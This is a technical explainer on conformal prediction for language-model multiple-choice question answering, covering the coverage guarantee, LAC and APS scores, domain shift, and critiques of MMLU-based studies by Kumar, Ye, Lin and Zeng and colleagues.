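# Conformal prediction for multiple-choice question answering with language models, and its limits for free-form answers

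## How conformal prediction builds answer sets with a guaranteed hit rate

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for attaching a known error rate to the output of a predictive model. It returns a *prediction set*, a list of candidate answers, instead of a single answer. Over many questions, the list contains the correct answer at least as often as the user has asked, for example 90% of the time. The share of questions whose set contains a correct answer is called the *coverage*. The method works with any model, but a weak model gets longer lists. According to the historical notes in the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024), Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their colleagues developed the method in the late 1990s. In 2002, Papadopoulos and co-workers added split conformal prediction, a variant that takes less computation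 and is the one most people now use.

Language researchers adopted conformal prediction later. Campos, Farinhas and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing*, counted 16 computer-science preprints containing the phrase "conformal prediction" in 2018 and 224 in 2023. The method is attractive partly because it needs no retraining, which is expensive for large language models. It is easiest to apply to multiple-choice exams, where the possible answers are few and already written down, and exactly one is correct.

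### From a question to four probabilities

Multiple-choice exams are a standard way of testing language models. The best-known collection, MMLU, has four-option questions from 57 subjects, among them elementary mathematics, US history and law. The tester gives the model a question, its options with the letters A to D, and a closing line such as "Answer:". A language model works by assigning a number, called a logit, to every word or word fragment that could come next. The tester reads off the logits of the four letters, ignores all the others, and rescales the four into probabilities with the softmax function:

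p(A) = exp(z_A) / [exp(z_A) + exp(z_B) + exp(z_C) + exp(z_D)]

Here z_A is the logit of the letter A, and the other three options get their probabilities the same way. *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2023) and *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2024) both use this method, the second with six options per question.

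A model can give option B a probability of 0.9 without being right on 90% of such questions. The actual share may be 97% or 70%. Kumar and colleagues measured the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy for LLaMA-13B, an early open model from Meta, and found it fairly small, from 1% in high school biology to 7% in marketing. However, the largest gap at any one confidence level was considerable in most subjects, and no theorem limits either figure for other models or exams. Listing the most likely options until their probabilities add up to 0.9 therefore does not guarantee 90% coverage, because the probabilities are inaccurate.

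Conformal prediction uses questions with known answers to measure how low a probability the model tends to give the correct option, then sets the cut-off for new questions based on that. It does not change the model's probabilities.

### The procedure, with nine questions

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the procedure in the form that most later work follows. It requires a trained model and a *calibration set* of n questions with known answers that the model did not see in training.

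1. Choose an error rate α, the share of misses that is acceptable. The target coverage is 1 − α.
2. Choose a *nonconformity score*, a number that is high when an answer fits the question badly in the model's view. The simplest choice is one minus the option's probability.
3. Compute the score of the correct answer for each of the n calibration questions.
4. Sort these n scores from low to high and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ and the half-brackets mean rounding up. This is the *threshold*.
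5. For a new question, compute the score of every option and keep those at or below the threshold. The options that remain are the prediction set.

Suppose nine calibration questions give the scores 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.41, 0.55, 0.68 and 0.90. The model gave the correct option a probability of 0.95 on the first question and 0.10 on the last. With α = 0.2, k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, and the eighth smallest score is 0.68. An option stays in the answer set if one minus its probability is at most 0.68, so its probability must be at least 0.32.

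| Option probabilities (A, B, C, D) | Prediction set at α = 0.2 | Prediction set at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.07, 0.03 | A, B | A, B |
| 0.92, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 | A | A |
| 0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22 | none | A, B, C, D |

The set for the first question contains two answers. The set for the second contains one, which makes it a *singleton*. The set for the third is empty because the model spread its probability so evenly that no option reaches 0.32. An empty set is always a miss, so it counts toward the 20% of misses that the user agreed to accept. A user who doesn't want empty sets can add the top option back, since adding an answer to a set never lowers coverage.

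The last column gives the answer sets for a user who tolerates a miss rate of only 10%. Now k = 9, the threshold rises to 0.90, and every option with a probability of at least 0.10 stays in the set. The third question goes from no answers to all four, although neither the model nor the question has changed. People often use *set size*, the number of answers in the set, to measure the model's uncertainty. With this score, that requires some care, because the same roughly equal probabilities can produce either an empty set or a full one.

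### Why the guarantee holds

The proof rests on one assumption, *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the n calibration questions and the new question together leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from a single source meet this condition. Studies on exam benchmarks normally use a random split of a fixed question bank, which also meets it, even though the draws are not independent (a question that lands in one half cannot land in the other). The condition fails if the calibration questions come from one subject and the test questions from another. It also fails if the model was trained on the calibration questions but not the new one, because its scores on the familiar questions will then be too low and the threshold too strict.

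The correct answer to the new question also has a score, which is still unknown. Together with the n calibration scores, it makes n + 1 scores. If no two are equal, exchangeability means the new score is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, so each rank has probability 1/(n+1).

The prediction set contains the correct answer exactly when the new score is no higher than the k-th smallest calibration score. In that case at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below it, so it ranks among the lowest k of all n + 1 numbers. The reverse also holds: if it ranks among the lowest k, it cannot exceed the k-th smallest calibration score. There are k favourable ranks out of n + 1, and therefore

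P(the set contains the correct answer) = k/(n+1) = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1) ≥ 1 − α.

Rounding up adds less than one to the numerator, so the coverage also stays below 1 − α + 1/(n+1). With 1,000 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the coverage is between 90% and 90.1%. In the example with nine questions, it is exactly 8/10. The argument assumes nothing about the model, and nothing about the exam except exchangeability. It holds for any n, whereas many statistical guarantees hold only in the limit of large samples.

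Tied scores affect only the upper bound on coverage. With ties, coverage can exceed the target by more than 1/(n+1), and Angelopoulos and colleagues bound the extra amount by the probability that the new score ties with a calibration score. Softmax probabilities have many decimals and rarely tie. If a system expressed its confidence only in round figures such as 0.8 or 0.9, its scores would tie constantly, and its answer sets could be larger than the target requires. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that adding a tiny amount of random noise to the scores removes the problem.

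The guarantee fails without the n + 1 in the rule. Suppose the user accepts one miss in three. Without the n + 1, the threshold would be the sixth of the nine scores, 0.41, which covers exactly two-thirds of the calibration questions. But the new score has only a 60% chance of being among the lowest six of the ten scores. With the n + 1, the threshold is the seventh score, 0.55, which raises the chance to 70%. The difference between the two thresholds' coverage shrinks as n grows and is negligible at a thousand questions.

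A calibration set can also be too small for the chosen error rate. If α is below 1/(n+1), then k equals n + 1, but there are only n scores. By convention, the threshold is then infinite, so the method returns every option for every question, however good the model is. An error rate of 10% therefore needs at least 9 calibration questions, 5% needs at least 19, and 1% needs at least 99.

### Two common scores

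The guarantee holds for any score, even a meaningless one, but the score determines how large the answer sets are and which questions get the large ones. Most work on multiple-choice questions uses one of two scores.

The score in the worked example, one minus the option's probability, is called LAC, for "least ambiguous set-valued classifiers". It applies the same probability cut-off to every question, and its main advantage is small answer sets. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, proved that scoring each answer by the inverse of its true conditional probability gives the smallest average set of any method valid under exchangeability, for any data distribution and any number of calibration questions. One divided by p and one minus p put answers in the same order, and conformal prediction uses only the order, so LAC would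 be optimal if the model's probabilities were the true ones. Because they are not, the result is best taken as a reason to expect short sets from LAC when the model is decent.

The drawback is that a single cut-off tends to cover easy questions more often than the target and hard ones less often. Angelopoulos and Bates warn of this, as do Ye and colleagues. For the third question in the table, at α = 0.2, the model is too uncertain for any option to meet the cut-off, so the set is empty and cannot contain the correct answer.

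The second score, APS, for "adaptive prediction sets", addresses this. It sorts the options from most to least likely and scores each one by the running total of probability down to and including that option. If π₁ is the likeliest option, π₂ the next, and so on, then

s(x, π_j) = p(π₁) + p(π₂) + … + p(π_j).

APS builds on the recipe of listing options until their probabilities add up to 1 − α, which would give the right coverage on each question separately if the probabilities were perfect. It keeps the running total but uses the calibration questions to set the stopping point. The four options score 0.55, 0.90, 0.97 and 1.00 on the first question of the table, 0.92, 0.97, 0.99 and 1.00 on the second, and 0.28, 0.54, 0.78 and 1.00 on the third. APS needs its own calibration scores, so the threshold of 0.68 does not carry over. If the new threshold were 0.95, the three sets would hold two,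 one and three answers, and the hard third question would no longer get the empty set that LAC gave it.

With a threshold of 0.91, the plain APS rule would return no answers for the second question, even though the model is surest about it, because the first option already scores 0.92. Angelopoulos and Bates avoid empty sets by adding the next option. At a threshold of 0.95, their version gives sets of three, two and four answers. In general, APS adapts better to difficulty than LAC, but its sets are larger on average. Someone who wants the shortest lists over a whole exam would therefore pick LAC, while someone who cares about the hard questions has reason to use APS. With either score, the guarantee applies to the exam as a whole, not to each question.

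### What the 90% averages over

The proof guarantees *marginal* coverage, which is an average over questions and over draws of the calibration set. Coverage can be much lower for some groups of questions than for others. Angelopoulos and Bates give the extreme case of two groups that make up 90% and 10% of a population. If the sets always cover in the large group and never in the small one, overall coverage is 90% and the guarantee holds. An exam with nine history questions for every logic question could have this problem, with every history set containing the correct answer and every logic set missing it.

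If a subject makes up a share δ of the questions, its miss rate cannot exceed α/δ, because the miss rate over the whole exam is at most α. With an overall miss rate of 10%, a subject that makes up half the exam can have a miss rate of at most 20%. For a subject with a tenth of the questions, the limit is 100%, which offers no protection. To hold every subject of that size to 10% this way, the user would have to set α = 0.01 for the whole exam, which would make the answer sets much larger in all subjects.

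When the subjects are known in advance, it is better to calibrate each one separately. The user computes one threshold from the history questions and another from the logic questions, then applies to each new question the threshold for its subject. The rank argument works within each subject, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 1 − α in each. Calibration questions can also be grouped by correct letter, with one threshold for A, another for B and so on, which would help with a model that favours a particular letter. Separate calibration needs more data, because a thousand calibration questions over 57 subjects leave about 18 for each, which is too few for an error rate of 5%.

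Extending the guarantee to each individual question would force the answer sets to be large on average if questions are so varied that the one being asked has no chance of appearing in the calibration set. Suppose such a question has options A to D. The calibration data would look the same whichever option was correct, so a method that promises coverage of 1 − α in every case must include each option with probability at least 1 − α. With K options, the average set size is therefore at least (1 − α)K. Tibshirani and colleagues prove this in general and note that the trivial rule of returning every option with probability 1 − α and none otherwise does equally well.

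The theorem applies to methods that guarantee per-question coverage for every possible distribution of questions and answers. A particular model may still come close to per-question coverage on a particular exam, but a tester can check this only by experiment.

One such check is to group the test questions by the size of their prediction sets and compute the coverage in each group. Users can easily misread the guarantee as applying to every group. An empty set never contains the correct answer and a full set always does, so coverage in the other groups can differ from 90%. For example, suppose 400 of 1,000 questions get the full set of four options and 600 get a single answer. If 500 of the single answers are correct, overall coverage is exactly 90%, but the single answers are right only 83% of the time. The guarantee does not control that 83%, which is the figure that matters to anyone who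 plans to act only on single answers. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend reporting the lowest coverage found in any size group.

The guarantee also averages over calibration draws, but a user normally calibrates once and keeps the threshold. The coverage over all future questions is then a fixed number, which may be above or below the target. If the questions are independent draws from one source and the scores have no ties, the distribution of this number across calibration draws is known exactly. Replacing each score with the share of all possible scores below it turns the calibration scores into n random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The coverage is the k-th smallest of these numbers, which follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k.

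For the nine calibration questions in the example, coverage follows a Beta(8, 2) distribution. Its mean is the guaranteed 0.8, but coverage has roughly a one in five chance of being below 70% and a 7% chance of being below 60%. With 50 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 4 percentage points. With 1,000 it is slightly under one point, so coverage usually falls between 88% and 92%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration questions for most purposes. A user who needs more protection against an unlucky calibration sample can use a slightly smaller α, chosen from the same Beta distribution so that coverage falls below the target with only, say, 5% probability. This requires independent draws, a stronger condition than the exchangeability required for the average guarantee.

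### How well a guesser does

The guarantee holds even for a useless model, so reaching 90% coverage is no sign of skill. Skill shows in how small the sets are, compared with those a method with no knowledge would produce at the same coverage.

Take a method that picks its set without looking at the question, on an exam where the correct answer is equally likely to be any of the K options. Whatever its rule, the chance that a set of a given size contains the correct answer is that size divided by K. Averaging over questions,

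coverage = (average set size)/K, so average set size = (1−α)K at coverage 1 − α.

To reach a 90% hit rate on questions with four options, the guesser needs to include 3.6 options on average. It needs 3.2 for an 80% hit rate with four options, and 5.4 for 90% with six. The trivial rule above achieves the 3.6 average by returning all four options nine times out of ten and none the tenth time. Conformal prediction with random numbers as scores produces sets of about the same average size, because it keeps a random selection of options just large enough to reach the target hit rate.

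The baseline for judging reported set sizes is (1−α)K, the average size that achieves 1−α coverage without reading the question. With four options and 90% coverage, the baseline is 3.6, so an average of 3.4 is barely better. The impossibility result gave the same figure, so a guarantee for each separate question would require sets as large on average as those built without a model.

The random-guessing baseline assumes that correct answers are spread evenly over the options. If an exam includes options that are never correct, a method can learn to exclude them without understanding any question. With six options, two of which are never correct, a guesser who excludes those two needs an average of 3.6 options instead of 5.4. A model that averages 4 options would look far better than the 5.4 baseline but be slightly worse than this guesser.

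Sets can also become too small to be useful. Suppose a model's top answer is right 95% of the time and the user asks for 90% coverage. Returning only the top answer would already exceed the target. But without ties, split conformal prediction gives almost exactly 90% coverage, so LAC must discard a correct top answer on at least about 5% of the questions, leaving those sets empty. With a model this accurate, it makes more sense to choose a smaller α or always keep the top answer. Average set size is informative mainly when the model's accuracy is below the target coverage.

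When a multiple-choice question lists the correct answer, returning all K options always covers it, so a user can ask for any error rate, even zero, and a long enough list will achieve that rate. The method relies on this whenever the calibration set is too small for the chosen α or the scores are bad. If the correct answer was left out by mistake, no set can cover it. Free-text questions have no full list of answers to return.

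## The first test: LLaMA-13B on sixteen exam subjects

In 2023 Kumar and colleagues at Harvard and MIT applied conformal prediction to LLaMA-13B's answers on MMLU. To their knowledge, nobody had tried the method before with a large language model on a classification task. Later models do far better on this exam and would get much smaller answer sets, so the set sizes below are mainly of historical interest. But the experiment is simple enough that most of its results can be compared with what the theory predicts.

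### Setup

Kumar and colleagues chose 16 of the 57 MMLU subjects, each with at least 100 questions, from computer science, medicine and business. Each prompt began with one solved example, followed by a statement that the model was the world's best expert in the subject and an instruction to reason step by step. The model could not write out any reasoning, because the prompt ended with "The correct answer is option:" and the researchers took the logits of the four answer letters at that point.

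The researchers wrote ten prompts per subject, identical except for the solved example, and averaged the softmax probabilities across the ten. GPT-4 generated the examples, and they checked them for correctness. Examples from MMLU were longer on average, but gave about the same accuracy when both kinds of prompt stayed under 700 tokens.

The nonconformity score was LAC, which is one minus the averaged probability. For each subject, the researchers calibrated on a random half of the questions, tested on the other half, and averaged the results over 100 such splits. Because they calibrated each subject separately, the guarantee applies to each subject, not only to the exam as a whole.

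### Coverage

Average coverage reached the 90% target in all 16 subjects. It was 91% in marketing, 93% in public relations, and 94% in both management and computer security.

The last three figures are higher than they should be. With n calibration questions and no tied scores, average coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n+1). Every subject had at least 50 calibration questions, so average coverage should be at most 92%. Chance is an unlikely explanation for 94%, because an average over 100 splits should be accurate to within about a point. Tied scores could produce the excess, and so could a threshold set one or two ranks too high, since each rank adds about 2 points of coverage when n is 50. The excess does not violate the guarantee, but it makes the answer sets larger than necessary.

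Averaging over 100 splits also hides how much coverage can vary for a user who calibrates only once. With 50 calibration questions, coverage follows a Beta(46, 5) distribution, which has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. The user has about a one in nine chance of getting coverage below 85%, and about a one in fifty chance of getting coverage below 80%. Measured coverage on a single split varies even more, with a standard deviation of about 6 points, because the test half also has only about 50 questions. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that individual splits may miss the target.

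### Set sizes compared with guessing

The table gives the average set sizes that Kumar and colleagues found. The last row gives the set size that someone guessing without reading the question would need.

| Subject | Set size at 90% target | Set size at 80% target |
|---|---|---|
| Formal logic | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| College chemistry | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Machine learning | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| College computer science | 3.5 | 3.1 |
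| Professional accounting | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Professional medicine | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Business ethics | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| College medicine | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Anatomy | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Clinical knowledge | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| High school computer science | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| High school biology | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Management | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Public relations | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Computer security | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Marketing | 2.4 | 1.6 |
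| *Guessing* | *3.6* | *3.2* |

At the 90% target, the sets for formal logic, college chemistry and machine learning were no smaller than a guesser's. Those for college computer science and professional accounting were smaller by 0.1 options, which is about the margin of error. In these five subjects the method met its guarantee with almost no information about the answers. Over all 16 subjects, the average set had 3.3 of the four options, so it excluded 0.7, compared with 0.4 for the guesser. Marketing was the clear exception, with sets half the size of a guesser's at the 80% target.

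If coverage in formal logic was 94%, as in computer security, a random guesser would have needed an average of 3.76 options, so the model's average of 3.7 does not show that it did worse than chance.

Sets for the formal logic questions averaged 3.7 options. No set can hold more than four, so at least 70% of these questions got all four options, which always include the correct answer. If overall coverage was 90%, the remaining sets contained the correct answer at most two-thirds of the time, since (0.90 − 0.70)/0.30 = 0.67. If overall coverage was 94%, that limit rises to 80%. For comparison, three options picked at random contain the correct answer 75% of the time.

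Better calibration did not mean smaller answer sets. The model's probabilities were best calibrated in high school biology, but the sets there averaged 3.2 options. They were worst calibrated in marketing, where the sets were smallest. A model that gave every option a probability of 25% and was right a quarter of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its answer sets would not help narrow down the answer.

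### Accuracy by set size

In every subject, the model's top answer was correct less often when the prediction set was larger. Sets with only one answer were correct close to 90% of the time in most subjects, well above the model's accuracy over all questions. Conformal prediction does not guarantee this pattern, but the results support Kumar and colleagues' recommendation to use set size to decide which answers to trust.

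However, the average set sizes limit how common singletons can have been. If the average set size is s, at most (4 − s)/3 of the sets can be singletons, because the other sets hold no more than four answers each. That gives at most 10% of questions in formal logic, 20% in business ethics and 53% in marketing. A user who acted only on single answers would have had to set aside at least seven out of ten questions in every medical subject.

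Kumar and colleagues also compared conformal sets with sets of a fixed size, containing the k most likely options for every question. Coverage of the fixed sets dropped sharply as k got smaller, while coverage of conformal sets of size one stayed near 90%. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because coverage at size one is measured on every question for the fixed sets but only on the questions where the model was most confident for the conformal sets. A fairer test would compare the two methods at the same average set size.

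One disadvantage of fixed sets is that k must be a whole number. If the top three options include the correct answer for 88% of the questions, a user who wants 90% must return all four every time. Conformal prediction can return all four for some questions and fewer for the rest. Kumar and colleagues did not compare filtering by set size with discarding answers whose top probability is low. That would be a stricter test of set size as a filter, since LAC builds its sets from the same probabilities.

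### Calibrating on one subject and testing on another

The guarantee requires exchangeability, and Kumar and colleagues tested what happens without it. They calibrated on each subject in turn and measured coverage on each of the others. Coverage was close to 90% when they calibrated and tested on the same subject, but across different subjects it ranged from roughly 10 points below the target to 7.5 points above. For example, calibrating on high school computer science gave about 83% coverage on business ethics.

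The threshold from high school computer science keeps every option above a certain probability. In business ethics, the model gave the correct option a probability below that threshold more often, so the sets missed it more often. When the calibration subject is harder than the test subject, coverage is instead too high and the sets are larger than they need to be.

Thresholds transferred between clinical knowledge, anatomy and high school biology with smaller deviations. Kumar and colleagues point out that these subjects are similar in both topic and accuracy. Accuracy is probably the better guide, because the threshold depends only on how the scores of the correct answers are distributed, so it would transfer perfectly between two unrelated subjects with the same distribution. High school and college computer science are close in topic, but their average set sizes were 3.2 and 3.5, so a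 threshold from the first would probably be too strict for the second.

The 83% figure is weak evidence about those two subjects. Even if the calibration and test sets were random samples of 100 questions each from the same subject, coverage would vary with a standard deviation of about 4 points. Among the 240 pairs of different subjects, some shortfalls of 7 points would appear by chance, at least among the subjects with few questions. Finding out how common real shortfalls are requires larger question banks and more models.

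### Later evidence on shifts between subjects

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, using 16 open models and the six-option version of MMLU from Ye and colleagues, which has 10,000 questions in 17 subjects. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another for all 272 ordered pairs, using LAC with a target coverage of 90%. With nearly 600 questions per subject on average, chance alone would produce a standard deviation in coverage of less than 2 percentage points.

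For every model, coverage fell well below 90% on some pairs. For several models, median coverage was below 90%, so more than half of the pairs missed the target.

A company that calibrates on a benchmark and then answers customers' questions faces the same problem. It does not know whether the new questions are harder for the model, and it cannot measure coverage without the correct answers. The surest remedy is to have experts answer a random sample of the real questions and calibrate on those. Even 50 questions are enough for a valid guarantee on further questions of the same kind, though coverage would vary widely, as calculated above.

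Lin and colleagues propose a method for users who have a batch of the new questions but no answers to them. It gives more weight to the calibration questions that resemble the new ones:

1. A sentence-embedding model turns every question into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning.
2. A classifier learns to tell the calibration questions from the new ones. The more a calibration question looks like a new one to the classifier, the larger its weight w.
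3. The threshold is the lowest score at which the calibration questions at or below it hold a share 1 − α of the total weight. The total includes an extra weight λ, equal to the largest single w, which stands in for the new question.

If all the weights are 1, this is the standard rule, with λ corresponding to the extra 1 in n + 1. If a few calibration questions have most of the weight, the method behaves as though the calibration set were small. With α = 0.1, it returns every option when a single question has more than a ninth of the calibration weight, which matches the standard method's minimum of nine calibration questions.

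The reweighting raised median coverage for all 16 models and made the sets modestly larger. It helped most on the pairs where standard calibration had fallen furthest short, and changed little where coverage was already sufficient. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the method corrects for the shift rather than just enlarging every set. This is suggestive, but enlarging every set would also help the worst pairs most, because pairs with coverage near 100% have little room to improve. A comparison with standard calibration at a smaller α, chosen to match the average set size, would settle the question, but their main experiments compare the two methods only at the same α.

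The method also has a weaker guarantee. Lin and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 1 − α minus a penalty that grows with the difference between the scores on the calibration questions and those on the new ones. The penalty is small if questions with similar embeddings get similar scores. Its size depends on the missing answers, so a user cannot calculate it. The experiments also used only one exam, where all questions have the same format. Lin and colleagues leave shifts over time and changes in wording to future work.

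### Using the disagreement between prompts

Kumar and colleagues averaged the probabilities from ten prompts, which discards how much the ten disagreed. In *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models*, Zeng, Prabhu and colleagues (2026) use that disagreement to make the sets smaller. They reason that a wrong option may score highly under one wording of a question and poorly under another, while a correct option should score well under most wordings.

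In the simplest version of their model, each option has a true score θ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ². The observed score f is θ plus noise with variance σ², which differs between options. The best estimate of the true score is then

(τ²f + σ²μ)/(τ² + σ²).

The noisier the score, the closer this estimate is to the overall mean. For example, if μ = 0 and τ² = 1, and two options both score 2 with noise variances of 0.25 and 4, the estimates are 1.6 for the stable option and 0.4 for the unstable one. A true score above 1 would put an option in the top 16% of all options. The chance of this is 91% for the stable option and 25% for the unstable one.

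Zeng and colleagues combine such probabilities, over all possible cut-offs for the top group, into a number called the r-value, which is low for options that are reliably near the top. A second version does not assume a normal distribution and instead counts how often an option ranks among the top k across different wordings. The r-value serves as the nonconformity score. The coverage guarantee still holds, because it applies to any score that is computed the same way for calibration and test questions.

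The MMLU test used a LLaMA model with 1 billion parameters, GPT-4.1 to reword the questions, and a 95% coverage target. The baseline was conformal prediction on averaged scores, much like the method of Kumar and colleagues. The largest reductions in average set size among the same 16 subjects were in marketing, from 2.865 to 2.754, and clinical knowledge, from 3.422 to 3.307. In three subjects the sets grew slightly, and the average over all 16 fell only from 3.61 to 3.58. Random guessing requires an average of 3.8 options for 95% coverage, and the r-value sets were larger than that in four subjects.

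In marketing, the gain is one fewer wrong option for every nine questions. This required generating and scoring 20 reworded versions per question, which took two to three seconds.

Zeng and colleagues attribute the modest gains to the small number of options. At 95% coverage, the correct answers alone contribute 0.95 to the average set size, and no method can remove them without losing coverage. The rest is at most three wrong options per question. With so few options, rewording also can't change their order as much. In the hardest subjects, the model barely distinguishes right from wrong options, so the correct one is probably about as unstable as the others, and penalising instability does not help.

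The same method had much more effect on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 possible labels. With CLIP, a model that matches images to text, the average set size fell from 10.1 labels under standard conformal prediction to 5.7. Most of that reduction came from averaging the scores over different wordings, which alone lowered the average to 6.9. Even with 1,000 labels, the reduction was smaller for more accurate models. Across eight other image models, it went from 33.5% for the least accurate to 4.0% for the most accurate, whose sets averaged only about three labels under standard conformal prediction.

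## Comparing models by set size, with and without access to their probabilities

If two models reach the same coverage on the same exam, the one with the smaller answer sets has ruled out more wrong options. Ye and colleagues built a benchmark on this idea in 2024, because the usual leaderboards rank language models by accuracy and ignore their uncertainty. The models they tested date from 2023 and early 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the rankings are outdated. Whether set size is a sound way to compare models still matters, because later studies keep reporting it.

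### Five tasks with six options each

The benchmark has five tasks of 10,000 questions each. Besides MMLU, they include CosmosQA, which tests reading comprehension on everyday stories, and HellaSwag, where the model picks what is likely to happen next. The other two come from HaluEval, a collection for testing whether models can detect invented content. In one, the model picks a reply in a dialogue, and in the other, a summary of a news article.

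Ye and colleagues turned all five tasks into multiple-choice questions with six options each. The HaluEval questions had only two options, so the researchers added two more at random from other questions. They then added "I don't know" and "None of the above" to every question.

The researchers set a target coverage of 90% and used half of each task for calibration. They ran two methods, LAC and APS, under three prompts and averaged the results. LAC applies one probability cut-off to every question, while APS adds up probabilities from the top option down. The table shows the averages over the five tasks for models with 6 to 14 billion parameters.

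| Model | Accuracy | Coverage | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 74.0% | 92.9% | 2.17 |
| Yi-6B | 69.0% | 92.1% | 2.36 |
| Gemma-7B | 65.7% | 92.4% | 2.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.1% | 91.8% | 2.43 |
| Llama-2-13B | 60.4% | 91.6% | 2.56 |
| Qwen-7B | 59.9% | 92.1% | 2.63 |
| InternLM-7B | 49.3% | 91.0% | 3.41 |
| Llama-2-7B | 46.5% | 90.5% | 3.09 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 45.9% | 90.5% | 3.13 |
| MPT-7B | 27.2% | 90.2% | 3.57 |
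| Falcon-7B | 24.8% | 90.2% | 3.75 |

On these averages, ranking the models by set size gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy, except for InternLM-7B. Ye and colleagues emphasized the exceptions on individual tasks. Their three main claims are that more accurate models may be less certain, larger models may be less certain than smaller ones, and instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions) tends to make models less certain.

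### What set size adds to accuracy

Accuracy depends only on the model's top answer, but set size also depends on where the correct answer ranks when the top answer is wrong. Suppose two models each get 70% of four-option questions right. When they are wrong, the correct answer is always the first model's second choice, but is equally likely to be any of the second model's remaining three options. To reach 90% coverage, each model's sets must include the correct answer on two-thirds of the questions it gets wrong. The first model can do this by adding its second choice on two-thirds of all questions, for an average set size of 1.67. The second has to add two options to every set, for an average of 3. A model that also gives its top answer a lower probability on the questions it gets wrong can reach the same coverage with smaller sets.

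Ye and colleagues compared set size with perplexity, a common measure of uncertainty. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the entropy of the option probabilities. It runs from 1 when the model is certain to 6 when all six options are equally likely, so it can be read as a number of options to return. For InternLM-7B, perplexity gave an average of 3.40 options, almost the same as the 3.41 from conformal prediction, but coverage of the perplexity-based sets ranged from 83% on MMLU to 96% on HellaSwag. Entropy doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so swapping the probabilities of two options leaves it unchanged, even if the swap turns a right answer into a wrong one.

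This is a good argument for using set size to measure a model on a whole exam. But set size was barely better than the alternatives as a guide to individual answers. For InternLM-7B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 8.35% with set size, 8.46% with entropy and 8.61% with the top option's probability.

For the same model on MMLU, single-answer sets were right 80% of the time with LAC and 93% of the time with APS. The LAC figure is well below the 90% target, even though LAC met that target across the whole exam. But APS sets were larger on average, with 3.74 options compared with 3.23 for LAC.

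### Why accurate models sometimes got larger sets

Ye and colleagues supported their claim that accurate models can be less certain with four pairs of models in which the more accurate model had the larger sets. The next table gives the set sizes for each pair, with the more accurate model first. The third column shows the headline figures, the fourth shows results from LAC alone, and the last shows results from a separate run without the options "I don't know" and "None of the above".

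| Task | Models and accuracy | Headline set sizes | LAC only | Without the added options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | InternLM-7B (44%), MPT-7B (24%) | 3.63, 3.59 | 3.54, 3.62 | 3.13, 3.75 |
| MMLU | Qwen-7B (55%), Llama-2-7B (46%) | 3.26, 3.20 | 2.82, 3.05 | 2.78, 3.45 |
| HellaSwag | Qwen-14B (91%), Yi-6B (77%) | 2.02, 1.88 | 1.01, 1.53 | 1.54, 1.77 |
| Summaries | InternLM-7B (34%), Falcon-7B (25%) | 4.47, 3.92 | 4.43, 3.93 | 3.69, 3.77 |

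Three of the four pairs reverse with LAC alone, and all four reverse without the added options. The examples therefore seem to result more from the benchmark's design than from the models.

On HellaSwag, averaging set sizes across the two scores hides a large difference between them. Qwen-14B got 91% of the questions right, so its top answer alone would have met the 90% target. With LAC, its sets contained 1.01 options on average, the fewest of any model in the table. With APS, they contained 3.03, which ranked it sixth. The headline figure of 2.02 is the mean of these two results.

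APS can give large sets to a very confident model. If the model is nearly always right and highly confident, the running totals of the correct answers are close to 1, and so is the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.995 and a question has option probabilities of 0.98, 0.01, 0.004, 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001. The first three running totals are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.994, so APS keeps three options even though the first has a probability of 98%. The two extra options are little evidence of uncertainty, because each has a probability of 1% or less.

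Ye and colleagues averaged the two scores because their results disagreed. Separate rankings would be more useful, since the scores are designed for different purposes and anyone using the method will use only one of them.

Unequal coverage also distorts comparisons of set size. With APS, Qwen-14B covered 99% of the HellaSwag questions, although the target was 90%. The likely cause is that Ye and colleagues replaced every empty set with the model's top answer. Plain APS can return an empty set when the model is surest, and Qwen-14B's top answer is almost always right in those cases, so the replacement turned many misses into hits. Averaged over both scores, Qwen-14B's coverage was 95% on HellaSwag and on CosmosQA, while Falcon-7B's was 90% on both. More accurate models generally exceeded the target by more, which makes their sets look larger than the target required. A fairer comparison would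 adjust α for each model until all have the same measured coverage, or plot set size against coverage.

Replacing empty sets also ensures that every set has at least one answer. LAC sets for Qwen-14B on CosmosQA averaged 1.00 answers, so a better model could not have had a smaller average. Comparing models this accurate by set size would require a smaller α.

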